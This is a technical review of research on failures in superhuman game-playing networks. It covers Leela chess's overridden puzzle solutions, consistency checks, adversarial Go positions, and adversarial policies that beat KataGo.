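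To collect more cases, the researchers filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but kept the forgotten ones. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played. This excludes positions in which Leela could not have followed up the winning move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones that passed the same filters, so the failure is common in positions of this kind.

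Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the line. The winning move is usually forcing, giving check in 76.9% of the puzzles and capturing something in 77.9%. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela replaces the winning move with a quiet one. The share of sacrifices is high partly because the filters favour them, including among solved puzzles. In an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

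In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value network rates the position after the winning move above the position after Leela's choice. In the puzzle position itself, it gives a win an average probability of only 21.6%, against 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the winning move is played, the average for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. So a single forward pass from the puzzle position neither selects the winning move nor, on average, gives a win a high probability. The value network helps identify the winning move only when something outside the network, such as a search, plays that move and runs the network again on the resulting position.

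### Testing lookahead in the forgotten puzzles

A layer can also rank the winning move first without lookahead, so the logit lens alone cannot show that Leela worked out the solution. Leela's early layers favour captures, and most of the winning moves are captures. In the puzzle with the queen, the capture on f1 already ranked first at layer 0, long before the layers where the earlier tests found lookahead. A puzzle also counts as forgotten if the winning move ranked first at any layer before the last, so a weak policy has many chances to be right by luck.

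For this reason, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. For activation patching, they had to change one criterion for the corrupted puzzles. The earlier study required the winning move's probability to fall below 10%, but in forgotten puzzles it is often that low already, so they instead required the move's log odds to drop by at least 1.

The results followed the same pattern as in solved puzzles. In the middle and later layers, the square where the third move lands mattered far more than other squares. Its importance faded after layer 11, as the information moved to the first move's square. Lookahead counted as present when patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. This happened in 85.9% of the 5,597 testable puzzles, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

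The second test zeroed the one weight in head L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the puzzle with the queen, it cut the winning move's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Patching and zeroing had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles. The researchers attribute this to the winning move's lower starting probability.

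Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. Part of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

These tests show that lookahead is present and contributes to the winning move's remaining probability. They do not show that lookahead put the move in first place at an earlier layer. A separate test examined this in 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected lookahead and the winning move still ranked first at layer 13. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while zeroing the largest other weight in the head did so in 5.8%. L13H3, one of the other heads Cruz had identified as involved in lookahead, partly does the same job. Zeroing the corresponding weight there as well raised the figure to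 44.4%, against 7.5% for the control.

These figures are minimums, because the information can also reach the first move's square by other routes. But in more than half of the puzzles, the winning move kept its lead without either weight. In those puzzles, the lead could come from the other routes or from a simple tendency to favor checks and captures. The evidence that lookahead operates in forgotten puzzles is strong. The claim that lookahead produced the solution is well supported for a large minority of the puzzles tested and plausible for the rest.

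Each layer of Leela has an attention step, which moves information between squares, followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still leads after the last attention step, so it must lose its lead in the final feed-forward step, when squares no longer exchange information. This fits an override better than a failure to look ahead, which should show up earlier.

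### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe play. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes, so a network that rates them low will usually be right. To measure this preference, they used evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine that still scored positions with hand-written rules. These terms include the safety of each side's king and the threats each side is making.

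For each term c, they computed how the term would change after every legal move, and averaged the changes using a layer's move probabilities:

preference = Σ p(m) · (c after m − c now)

If a layer gives 80% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to a move that reduces it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or +4. By this measure, across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, the preferences shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

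This shift happens at the right depth to explain the override, but that is only a correlation. To test whether it causes the failures, the researchers changed the preference directly, a method known as steering. They calculated which small change in a layer's activations would most increase the final network's preference for a given term. Averaged over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares, this gave one direction for each term and layer. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations of every square:

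new activations = old activations + α · (average size of the activations) · direction

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α reduces the term's influence on the network. No puzzles were used to calculate the directions.

The best result came from reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the output layer. The researchers repeatedly chose the strength of this reduction on half of the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles and tested it on the other half, where the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With one fixed strength of −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same change recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting.

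Several checks support the link to safety. Steering in 50 random directions helped much less. When the procedure could select any of Stockfish's terms, it selected one related to safety in all 200 trials. The researchers also tested whether the terms merely stand for certain kinds of move, such as captures and checks. Terms that separated these moves well tended to steer better, but three of the four safety terms steered better than this relation predicts. The exception was the safety of the player's own king, which helped only in the last layers.

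Steering also works early in the network. When the researchers steered layer 2 toward exposing the opponent's king, the network solved 92.1% of the puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles that it recovered, about three-quarters of the winning move's gain in log odds came in the final layer. The early change therefore seems to help mainly by weakening the override, rather than by producing stronger solutions in the middle layers.

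However, steering does more than undo overrides. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones in the same set. These percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles had no earlier solution to recover. A network that plays more aggressively will solve more chess puzzles whether or not it is undoing overrides, because the solutions are often aggressive moves. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles fits the override explanation, but the 71.7% figure alone would overstate the evidence for it.

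The Stockfish terms are also only proxies. People wrote them for another program, they describe a position only one half-move ahead, and Leela may represent safety differently. The researchers have shown that reducing something closely related to caution restores many of the lost solutions, but they have not identified the final-layer weights that produce the preference, so the mechanism is not fully explained.

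### The training target

Leela's policy network is trained to match the visit counts of a search, not to solve puzzles. If that search had also favored the quiet moves, the network would only be doing what it was trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's training data.

The winning move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average and had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have received the right answer. The settings also rule out a problem that Grill and colleagues described, in which a search never tries a good move because the network gives it almost no probability. In this training run, the search treated each untried move at the root as a certain win, so in practice every move there got at least one visit.

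The researchers conclude that the fault lies in the network rather than in its training objective. This is right for each position taken separately, but training reduces the average error over all the positions that occur in self-play, and these puzzles most likely never occurred there. The last layer is very useful overall, since the full network is rated almost 600 points above layer 13. One would expect such training to produce a layer that helps in most games but does harm in a few rare sacrifices, because the training games probably contained too few positions of this kind to correct the preference.

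### A checkmate that Leela underrates

The missed checkmate in BT4, the newer Leela network, looks like a related failure. The checkmating move was a queen capture on h7, and the network assigned it a probability of only 28.8%. Lin and colleagues also traced which parts of the checkmate the network had computed before it produced that probability.

The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 controls h7, so the king cannot take the queen there, and because Black's rook on f7 does not defend that square. BT4 represents both facts. Strongly suppressing the features that carry the bishop's influence to h7 reduced the probability BT4 gave the checkmate to 0.7%. Copying the feature for the rook's defence onto h7, as if the rook guarded that square, reduced it to 9.3%. BT4 therefore represented the main facts needed to find the checkmate but still gave another move a higher probability.

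They then investigated how the g2 pawn interferes. When they switched off the pawn's feature, a later feature that tends to indicate whether White's queen is protected became 37% weaker, and a feature for possible checks by Black's rook or queen moved from g2 to g7.

But these individual steps explain only a small part of the pawn's effect. Suppressing the feature for the queen's protection directly raised the probability of the checkmate by 3.6 percentage points, while switching off the pawn's feature raised it by about 62. Most of the pawn's influence must work through routes the study did not identify.

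The case also differs from a typical forgotten puzzle because BT4's first choice was a pawn capture that gives check, not a quiet move. The researchers traced features instead of reading a move from each layer, so we do not know whether the checkmate ever ranked first at an earlier layer. The case is best read as a second example of defensive considerations outweighing a win, in a different network and with a different method, and not as a confirmed override.

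### From puzzles to attackers

Sandmann and colleagues describe chess puzzles as adversarial by construction because the winning move often goes against habits that work in ordinary games. The forgotten puzzles are adversarial in a stricter sense too, because the researchers selected them for Leela's failure. But they all come from games between people on Lichess, and nobody designed them to mislead Leela or steered a game towards them. The researchers also did not measure how often overrides happen in positions Leela reaches in its own games.

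An attacker would also have to turn the weakness into a win. In a forgotten puzzle, Leela misses a chance to win, but only in some of these puzzles do all the other moves lose. An opponent that knew of the bias could take risks that only a sacrifice would punish, expecting Leela's policy network not to play it. That would be a real exploit, but the study did not train an opponent to try it.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this network. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, across several sizes and generations of training, but they ran the lookahead and steering tests on only one network. There is even less evidence for Go. The one earlier use of the logit lens on a Go network that they cite, on Leela Zero, measured only how much the layers' outputs differ, so it doesn't show whether Go networks also find good moves and then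 discard them.

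## How can positions that mislead a strong network be found?

Sandmann and colleagues could recognise Leela's failures because every puzzle came with a known solution. Most positions have no known solution, and people can't reliably correct a program that plays far better than they do. Researchers have therefore looked for misjudged positions by comparing a program's evaluations with one another or with those of a deeper search. In a few small games and local Go problems, they could use exact answers.

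### Comparing a program with itself

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses pairs of positions whose correct evaluations must agree, even if nobody knows the correct evaluation. If the program's evaluations of the two positions differ by D, at least one evaluation is off by D/2 or more.

They tested four such rules in chess. When a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning, so the evaluation should stay the same. The evaluation should also hardly change after the program's own recommended move, because it should already assume the best play. Mirroring exchanges the two sides' pieces and gives the same position with the colours reversed, so each side should receive the evaluation the other had before. In a position without pawns or castling rights, direction doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting the board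 shouldn't change the evaluation.

The tests used the complete Leela program, with 400 visits of MCTS per position. Its evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. For three of the rules, the positions came from the middle of master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the board transformations the researchers generated random ones with eight pieces. The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's evaluations differed by more than a given amount:

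| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120. In one of them, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White checkmate. In other examples, rotating or mirroring the board into an equivalent position changed Leela's estimate of the player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points, so in that case at least one of the two estimates was wrong by at least 34.5 points.

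The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because it records the largest gap among several versions of the same board, and its positions are unlike those in real games.

Fluri and colleagues point out that an evaluation can pass these checks and still be wrong. A network that misjudges a position in the same way on every rotated board will pass. The checks can therefore miss systematic errors, the kind an opponent could most easily learn to exploit.

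### An inconsistency that comes from the search

A failed check also doesn't show which part of the program is at fault. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, demonstrate this with Stockfish, which relies on a much larger explicit search than Leela does. In a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish 15 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns when searching 20 half-moves deep. On the mirrored board, Black should have had the same advantage, but Stockfish put Black ahead by 2.17 pawns, which is usually enough to win. The two evaluations agreed at depth 21, disagreed again at 22 and 24, and agreed at every depth from 25 to 30.

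The researchers traced such differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Mirroring a position changes this order, which affects the lines the search examines by a given depth. When they changed the code so that the orders matched on both boards, most of the differences disappeared. They concluded that this is a normal feature of the search, not a bug.

In their results, the failure rate also depended heavily on the positions tested. They repeated a study by Méndez and colleagues that used many random positions and searched only ten half-moves deep. Even with the loosest tolerance, a difference of one pawn, about 10% of mirrored pairs failed, compared with close to 1% among positions from real games. On 21,000 Lichess positions searched to depth 20, there were almost no differences of more than 0.3 pawns. Searching deeper did not reduce the mirror failures in the original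 mixture of positions.

Leela's failures may have a different cause. They become rarer as it searches more, which suggests that many of them start in the network. But Fluri and colleagues tested the whole program and did not trace individual failures to the network or the search.

### Ordinary errors and optimised ones

Random sampling is a slow way to find severe errors, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then created new positions from the high-scoring ones by exchanging pieces between pairs and making small random changes, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square. It restarted from new random positions after at most 20 rounds, and stopped once it had examined 50,000 positions.

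With Leela at 1,600 visits, random sampling found a gap above 0.5 in about 25 of the 50,000 positions (0.05%). Three runs of the genetic algorithm found such gaps in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, or about 100 to 250. By the researchers' count, the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. This advantage held only for large gaps. Gaps above 0.05 appeared in about 9% of the algorithm's positions and 15% of the random ones.

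The failure rate on random positions estimates how often Leela fails on positions drawn in the same way, but these hardly ever occur in real games. The genetic algorithm's failure rate depends on how long and how well the algorithm searches, so it doesn't estimate how often Leela fails on any kind of position. Many of the algorithm's positions also descend from one another, so 250 failures may be variants of a few. Its higher rate does show that a simple procedure can move towards severe errors by following Leela's outputs, without access to the network's weights.

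*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measured errors in ordinary games between tournament programs. It counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points according to KataGo, running 1,000 visits. In contested positions, where the winning chances were between 10% and 90%, the programs made errors 2.1% of the time, less than half the rate of human professionals. Across all positions, their error rate was 21%, more than four times that of the professionals. Programs maximise their chance of winning, so they give up points when far ahead and try hopeless invasions when far behind.

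The 2.1% measures average play, so it can't rule out a rare weakness that an opponent could exploit. Since KataGo evaluated the moves, any mistake that it would also make doesn't count as an error.

### Harmless stones on a Go board

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for Go positions where a strong program makes a mistake that an amateur can recognise. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, inside territory that one player already controlled.

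In one position from an AlphaGo Zero self-play game, Black should play at E1 to kill a group of white stones. The researchers added stones at B19 and P1, which change nothing important. KataGo, searching with 50 visits, then played at E11 to save four black stones and gave up the much larger gain from killing the white group. Its policy network gave E1 such a low probability that a search of 50 visits did not discover how good the move was.

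To check that an added stone was harmless, the researchers used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. The estimates for the original and altered positions also had to be within 10 points of each other.

But the examiner used the same network as one of the programs under attack, so the added stones could mislead it too. The researchers therefore also made it evaluate the altered position after the move that had been best in the original, and used this result if it was higher than the examiner's unaided estimate. This helps if the examiner merely overlooks the old best move, but not if it also misjudges what follows.

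An attack on the value network succeeded if the network was roughly right about the original position and wrong by at least 50 points about the altered one. An attack on the choice of move succeeded if the program's new move lowered its winning chances by at least 50 points and the original best move was still good.

A game has about 600,000 altered positions on average, and running the examiner on all of them would take too long. A simple calculation removes most of them. Write v for the tested network's estimate, V for the examiner's, s for the original position and s′ for the altered one. A successful value attack requires |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5 and |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1. Together these imply

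|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.4

The examiner has already computed V(s), so testing this condition takes only one forward pass. The test eliminates more than 99% of the candidates, and the method is usually over 100 times faster than checking every position in full.

Adding up to two stones made KataGo's policy network choose a losing move in 92% of the 99 games tested, and made its value network wrong by at least 50 points in all of them. The three other programs tested were much weaker than KataGo, and their policy networks were somewhat easier to mislead. But two of them had value networks that were harder to mislead than KataGo's, so a stronger program didn't necessarily have a more robust value network.

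The researchers also attacked KataGo with search, using 19 of the games:

| Visits | Games with a misjudged value | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives 58% as the share of games in which KataGo with 50 visits plays a losing move, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to the value attack.)

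These percentages measure the share of games in which the attack found at least one suitable position, even if it was the only one among hundreds of thousands. When attacking KataGo's policy network, the algorithm ran the network on about 128,000 positions per game on average. A success rate of 92% therefore means that almost every game contains a position close to one that the network gets badly wrong, though the network may still handle nearly all the altered positions correctly.

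Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. When shown the original best move, they recognised all the mistakes made by networks alone, but only 70% of those made with search. Programs with search tended to avoid the most obvious blunders, so their remaining errors were harder for people to verify.

A serious objection is that the network may fail because the move history is unlike anything in its training, even if it could read the same stones correctly after a normal sequence. The programs receive the latest moves as well as the stones on the board, and each altered position follows one or two moves that no sensible player would make.

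Lan and colleagues found that the unrealistic move history explains part of the effect. In the example above, KataGo's policy network found E1 when the researchers gave it a different last move. Averaging the network's output over two orders of the same moves reduced the attack's success rate on the 19 games from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. Most attacks still worked, but the average gives the unrealistic history half the weight, so the test may understate how much the history matters.

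An opponent in a real game would also struggle to use these positions. In the two-stone version, each side has to waste a move, but an opponent controls only one side. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they found no systematic way to steer a program into these positions.

### Policy and value predictions that contradict each other

Researchers can also compare a program's policy and value networks with each other. AlphaZero's training improves each prediction separately and does not require them to agree. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) studies the consequences in noughts and crosses, a 4 × 4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are small enough for a computer to work out the correct result of a position.

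In noughts and crosses, AlphaZero with search learned to play perfectly, but its value network was confidently wrong about some positions, mainly ones that rarely or never came up in training. In some of these positions, the policy network picked the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Search kept the program playing well despite these errors, so its games did not reveal them.

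To measure the disagreement, the researchers turned the value network into a second policy. It gives each move a a probability based on v(a), the estimated value of the position after that move:

π_v(a) = e^v(a) / Σ e^v(b)

The sum runs over all legal moves b. They then measured how far this policy differs from the program's normal policy, π_p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π_p(a) · ln(π_p(a) / π_v(a)). The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical.

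This measure is flawed because values between −1 and 1 can't produce a very confident π_v. If one move wins and three lose, a network with perfect values and complete confidence in the winning move would still score about 0.34. This may help explain why, in the study, a version of AlphaZero trained from random starting positions scored worse on this measure than the ordinary version, even though it had almost no large value errors. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing similar networks than for showing how often the two predictions really conflict.

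For the larger games, the researchers made AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, choosing the move that its search rated lowest. This led to positions that its training had probably covered poorly. They collected late positions where the squared error of the value estimate was above 1, out of a possible 4, and found 10,241 in the 4 × 4 game and 52,768 in Connect Four.

The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The program chooses some of its self-play moves with π_v instead of the search, so errors in the value network affect the games it learns from. VISA-VIS also creates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies of each training position, and adds the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's to the training data.

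| Game | Measure | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 noughts and crosses | Squared value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4 × 4 noughts and crosses | Policy-value disagreement | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | Squared value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four | Policy-value disagreement | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The improvement is large, but the remaining squared error of 1.20 still corresponds to an error of about 1.1, slightly more than the distance between a win and a draw. The researchers selected these positions because ordinary AlphaZero failed on them, so the comparison favours any network that makes different mistakes. They did not report a new search for positions that defeat VISA-VIS, and did not try the method on chess or Go.

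In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the conflict usually ran the other way, with the value network rating the winning move highly and the policy network giving it a low probability. A conflict between the two takes little compute to detect and is a sign that a position deserves a closer look, but it doesn't show which prediction is wrong.

### Go problems with proven answers

Go has no complete solution, but a computer can sometimes prove the result of a local fight. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined problems about whether a group can survive. Its solver combines a neural network with MCTS and searches until it proves the answer, so the researchers could compare the network's first estimates with the proven answers.

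The network did badly on a rare pattern called *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures back on the points those stones occupied. In one problem, Black wins, but after an early move the network gave White a value of 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. In another, White can survive by sacrificing three stones. The policy network ranked the correct first move second, with a probability of 0.11, but after that move the value network gave Black 0.99. The search eventually corrected Black's value to −0.95.

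A very confident value estimate can therefore be completely wrong, and in the second problem it would have counted against a move that the policy network had already identified. The researchers suggest that such patterns were too rare in the training data. Their network was small and built for these problems, so the result doesn't show that KataGo makes the same error. The study's seven problems also can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are, because an amateur player picked them partly for their unusual patterns.

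### Generated puzzles that are costly for engines

Researchers can also train a network to compose difficult positions. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, first trained a model on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles. They then used reinforcement learning to reward counter-intuitive positions with a single solution. The counter-intuitiveness score depended mainly on how deep Stockfish had to search before it found the move it finally chose.

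The share of generated positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% in the Lichess collection. Like the rate from the genetic algorithm, the 2.5% measures the generator's output, not how often an engine struggles in normal play.

The training also showed that an optimiser can easily satisfy such a score in unhelpful ways. Early versions produced the same puzzle repeatedly or crowded the board with extra pieces. Others made positions harder for engines by giving the defender pointless checks, which lengthen the search without making the idea deeper. The researchers added filters for variety and realism, which reduced these problems but did not remove them.

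They list some of the results as puzzles adversarial to chess engines, because Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line. They say this is probably because the many pieces on the board create a very large number of lines to examine. These puzzles are evidence that some positions require a long search, but they don't show that a network misjudges them. The method also could not have rewarded a position that Stockfish never solves, because it treated the move Stockfish chose after its longest search as correct.

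## How do adversarial players beat superhuman Go programs?

Lan and colleagues found positions that mislead KataGo but had no systematic way to steer it into them. An adversarial policy uses legal moves to lead KataGo into such positions, and these policies beat it even when it searches far more than it needs to outplay any human.

The main results concern complete Go programs, though some come from policy networks playing without search. None of these studies tested the networks for learned lookahead.

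### Attacks on simulated robots and on AlphaZero

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the approach in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated robots. In one of their games, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze a runner that had learned by self-play and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% of the steps used to train the runner. Freezing the runner makes the problem much easier, because its reactions become part of the environment and an ordinary learning algorithm can look for the best way to win.

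The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner then moved so badly that it failed to reach the line.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. This blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to win.

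These robots were far from superhuman, however, and a small disturbance can make a robot fall over. Go is a harder test because the victim has to choose a bad move.

Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against AlphaZero in Go. It won about 20% of games when it trained against AlphaZero with 800 visits from the start. When it started against a version with one visit and moved up to 800 in stages, it won around 90%, according to the paper's text. Wang and colleagues instead read the paper's graph as showing win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They also estimated that this AlphaZero's strength was somewhere between that of a top-300 player and slightly above that of the best human. The result therefore left open whether the method would work against a clearly superhuman program.

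Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero whose value networks learned from different targets. The version that won about 77% of the games between them was easier to exploit. It lost about 40% of its games against its adversary, while the other version lost about 20% against its own.

### How to train an adversary for KataGo

The attack on KataGo grew out of a single position that Michael Dennis, one of Wang's co-authors, built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by joining them and capturing a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. A person can follow this rule easily, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The researchers suspect that KataGo struggles because Black must apply the rule without a mistake over a long sequence of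 moves.

No normal game would reach that position, so it didn't show that an opponent could beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues needed an adversarial player to show that. The player could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and anyone who runs a copy of the program has at least that much access.

The adversary is trained much as KataGo was, except that one of the two players is the victim, a frozen KataGo. The adversary trains only on its own turns, so that it learns to exploit the victim rather than copy it. The researchers call this victim-play. The adversary's network starts from random weights, and one forward pass takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's takes.

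The search also had to change. Ordinary MCTS assumes that the opponent will reply as the searching program itself would, so it treats traps as worthless. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds one particular reply, and the victim's policy network gives that reply a probability of 5%. An ordinary search that finds the reply will soon score the move as a loss. A search that samples the opponent's replies from the victim's policy network will pick that reply about one time in 20 and score the move at roughly 0.95.

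Wang and colleagues' version, adversarial MCTS, uses the PUCT rule to choose moves on the adversary's turns in the tree. On the victim's turns, the sampling form draws a move from the victim's policy network. The search averages only values from finished games and value estimates from positions where the adversary is to move, which are the positions the adversary's network learned from.

The sampling form correctly predicts the moves of a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates the strength of one that searches. The recursive form instead runs a complete search for the victim each time the adversary's search tree reaches the victim's turn. This multiplies the computation by the number of visits in each victim search. If the adversary uses 600 visits and the victim uses 4,096, one move requires about 2.5 million visits.

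The researchers therefore trained with the sampling form and used the recursive one mainly to measure how much a better prediction would help. In five games against a KataGo with a million visits per move, the adversary reached a winning position but then made a mistake and lost. The recursive form found the right move in all five. Simulating ten visits for the victim was enough in two of them, but the hardest required 100,000.

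A network with random weights loses nearly every game to KataGo, and it learns little about how to win from those losses. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns to predict things like who will own each point at the end, which it can do from lost games too. The researchers added a curriculum of networks that KataGo's developers had published from throughout its training. The adversary started against a weak early network and moved on to a later one when it won more than half of its games.

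The longest curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 used successively stronger networks without search. The rest used the strongest network and raised its search from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. In these later stages, the adversary had to win 75% of games before moving on.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. When people finish a game of Go, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo had trained under a version of the Tromp–Taylor computer rules in which nearly every stone left on the board counts as alive, so an empty area gives a player points only if no opposing stones border it.

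The adversary takes one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, in areas that KataGo controls. A human would consider those stones dead and the game lost for the adversary. KataGo's policy network then passes without capturing them. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and KataGo gets no points for the areas that still contain enemy stones.

Against KataGo without search, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last move in every game, and predicted a win by about 135 points on average. KataGo usually lost heavily.

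Passing was a blunder under the rules KataGo was playing by. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as part of its input, and had its options for human-style play switched off. This is their reply to the objection that KataGo only did what a sensible human would do and lost on a technicality.

Still, a short search is enough to stop the attack. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% when the adversary used the recursive search, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. This is probably because two passes end the game, so KataGo's search can reach the final position after two half-moves and score it exactly by the rules.

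The researchers also blocked the attack by adding a rule to KataGo's code that lets it pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory that the opponent could never take, even with unlimited moves in a row. The adversary then lost every game. The defended KataGo was almost as strong as the original, winning about 46% of the games between them.

But the rule created a new weakness. In a *seki*, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, which the defended program often could not do. One later adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the defended KataGo, though it lost to the original.

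### How the cyclic attack emerged

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the defended program and found the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, examined games from different stages of training to see how the attack developed.

At first, the adversary won by capturing stones in ways that followed no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, it had a recognisable method. It gave KataGo most of the board, let it build one very large group with few liberties, and left many single stones of its own in atari nearby. KataGo often ensured its own defeat by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group. This method worked against the policy network alone but almost never against a program that searched with 4,096 visits.

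The large groups were sometimes rings. From about 270 million training steps on, the adversary tried to form rings in most games, but it did not consistently beat strong searching opponents until near 500 million steps, once it had learned to set traps that became inescapable several moves before the capture.

As the adversary learned to beat strong networks, it began to do worse against one of KataGo's weakest. The team's analysis suggests that this weak network played more defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the large group, even though the network evaluated the positions no better than the strong ones did.

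The finished adversary, using 600 visits per move, won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo without search. Against 4,096 visits, it won 95.7% of games, and 97.3% when the researchers removed the rule about passing. The attack therefore doesn't depend on that rule. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, KataGo is already superhuman at a few hundred visits. (The adversary won most of its games even against ten million.)

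Earlier versions of the adversary show how the win rate rose with the cost of training:

| Training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Games won against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 7.6% | 94% |
| 14.0% | 95.7% |

The adversary trained on fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo did. It used a larger percentage of KataGo's training compute because KataGo searched heavily in the later stages of the curriculum, which made each of those games take more compute.

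The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits, and more visits didn't help, so deeper search does not explain these wins. The method is not trivial, however, because simple scripted opponents, such as one that plays random moves around the edge and one that mirrors KataGo's moves, almost never beat the defended program. The attack succeeded only on boards of 12 × 12 or larger.

### One game, from the first trap to the capture

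Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. The defended KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary plays White.

White's first moves are poor, and before move 10 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its winning chances at over 90%. At move 20, White starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, since Black is strong around it and it has no room for two eyes. Elsewhere White stays near the edges and leaves the centre to Black.

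At move 74, White begins to use its dead stones. Black's stones in the top left come to surround them in a loop. Over more than a hundred moves, White surrounds the loop from the outside, cutting it off from the rest of Black's stones.

Black can still save the ring with straightforward moves. Pelrine judged that any human of KataGo's normal strength would find them at once, and that someone who had played for only a few months might too. Black's last chance comes just before White closes the trap at move 189. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black can't make up the loss.

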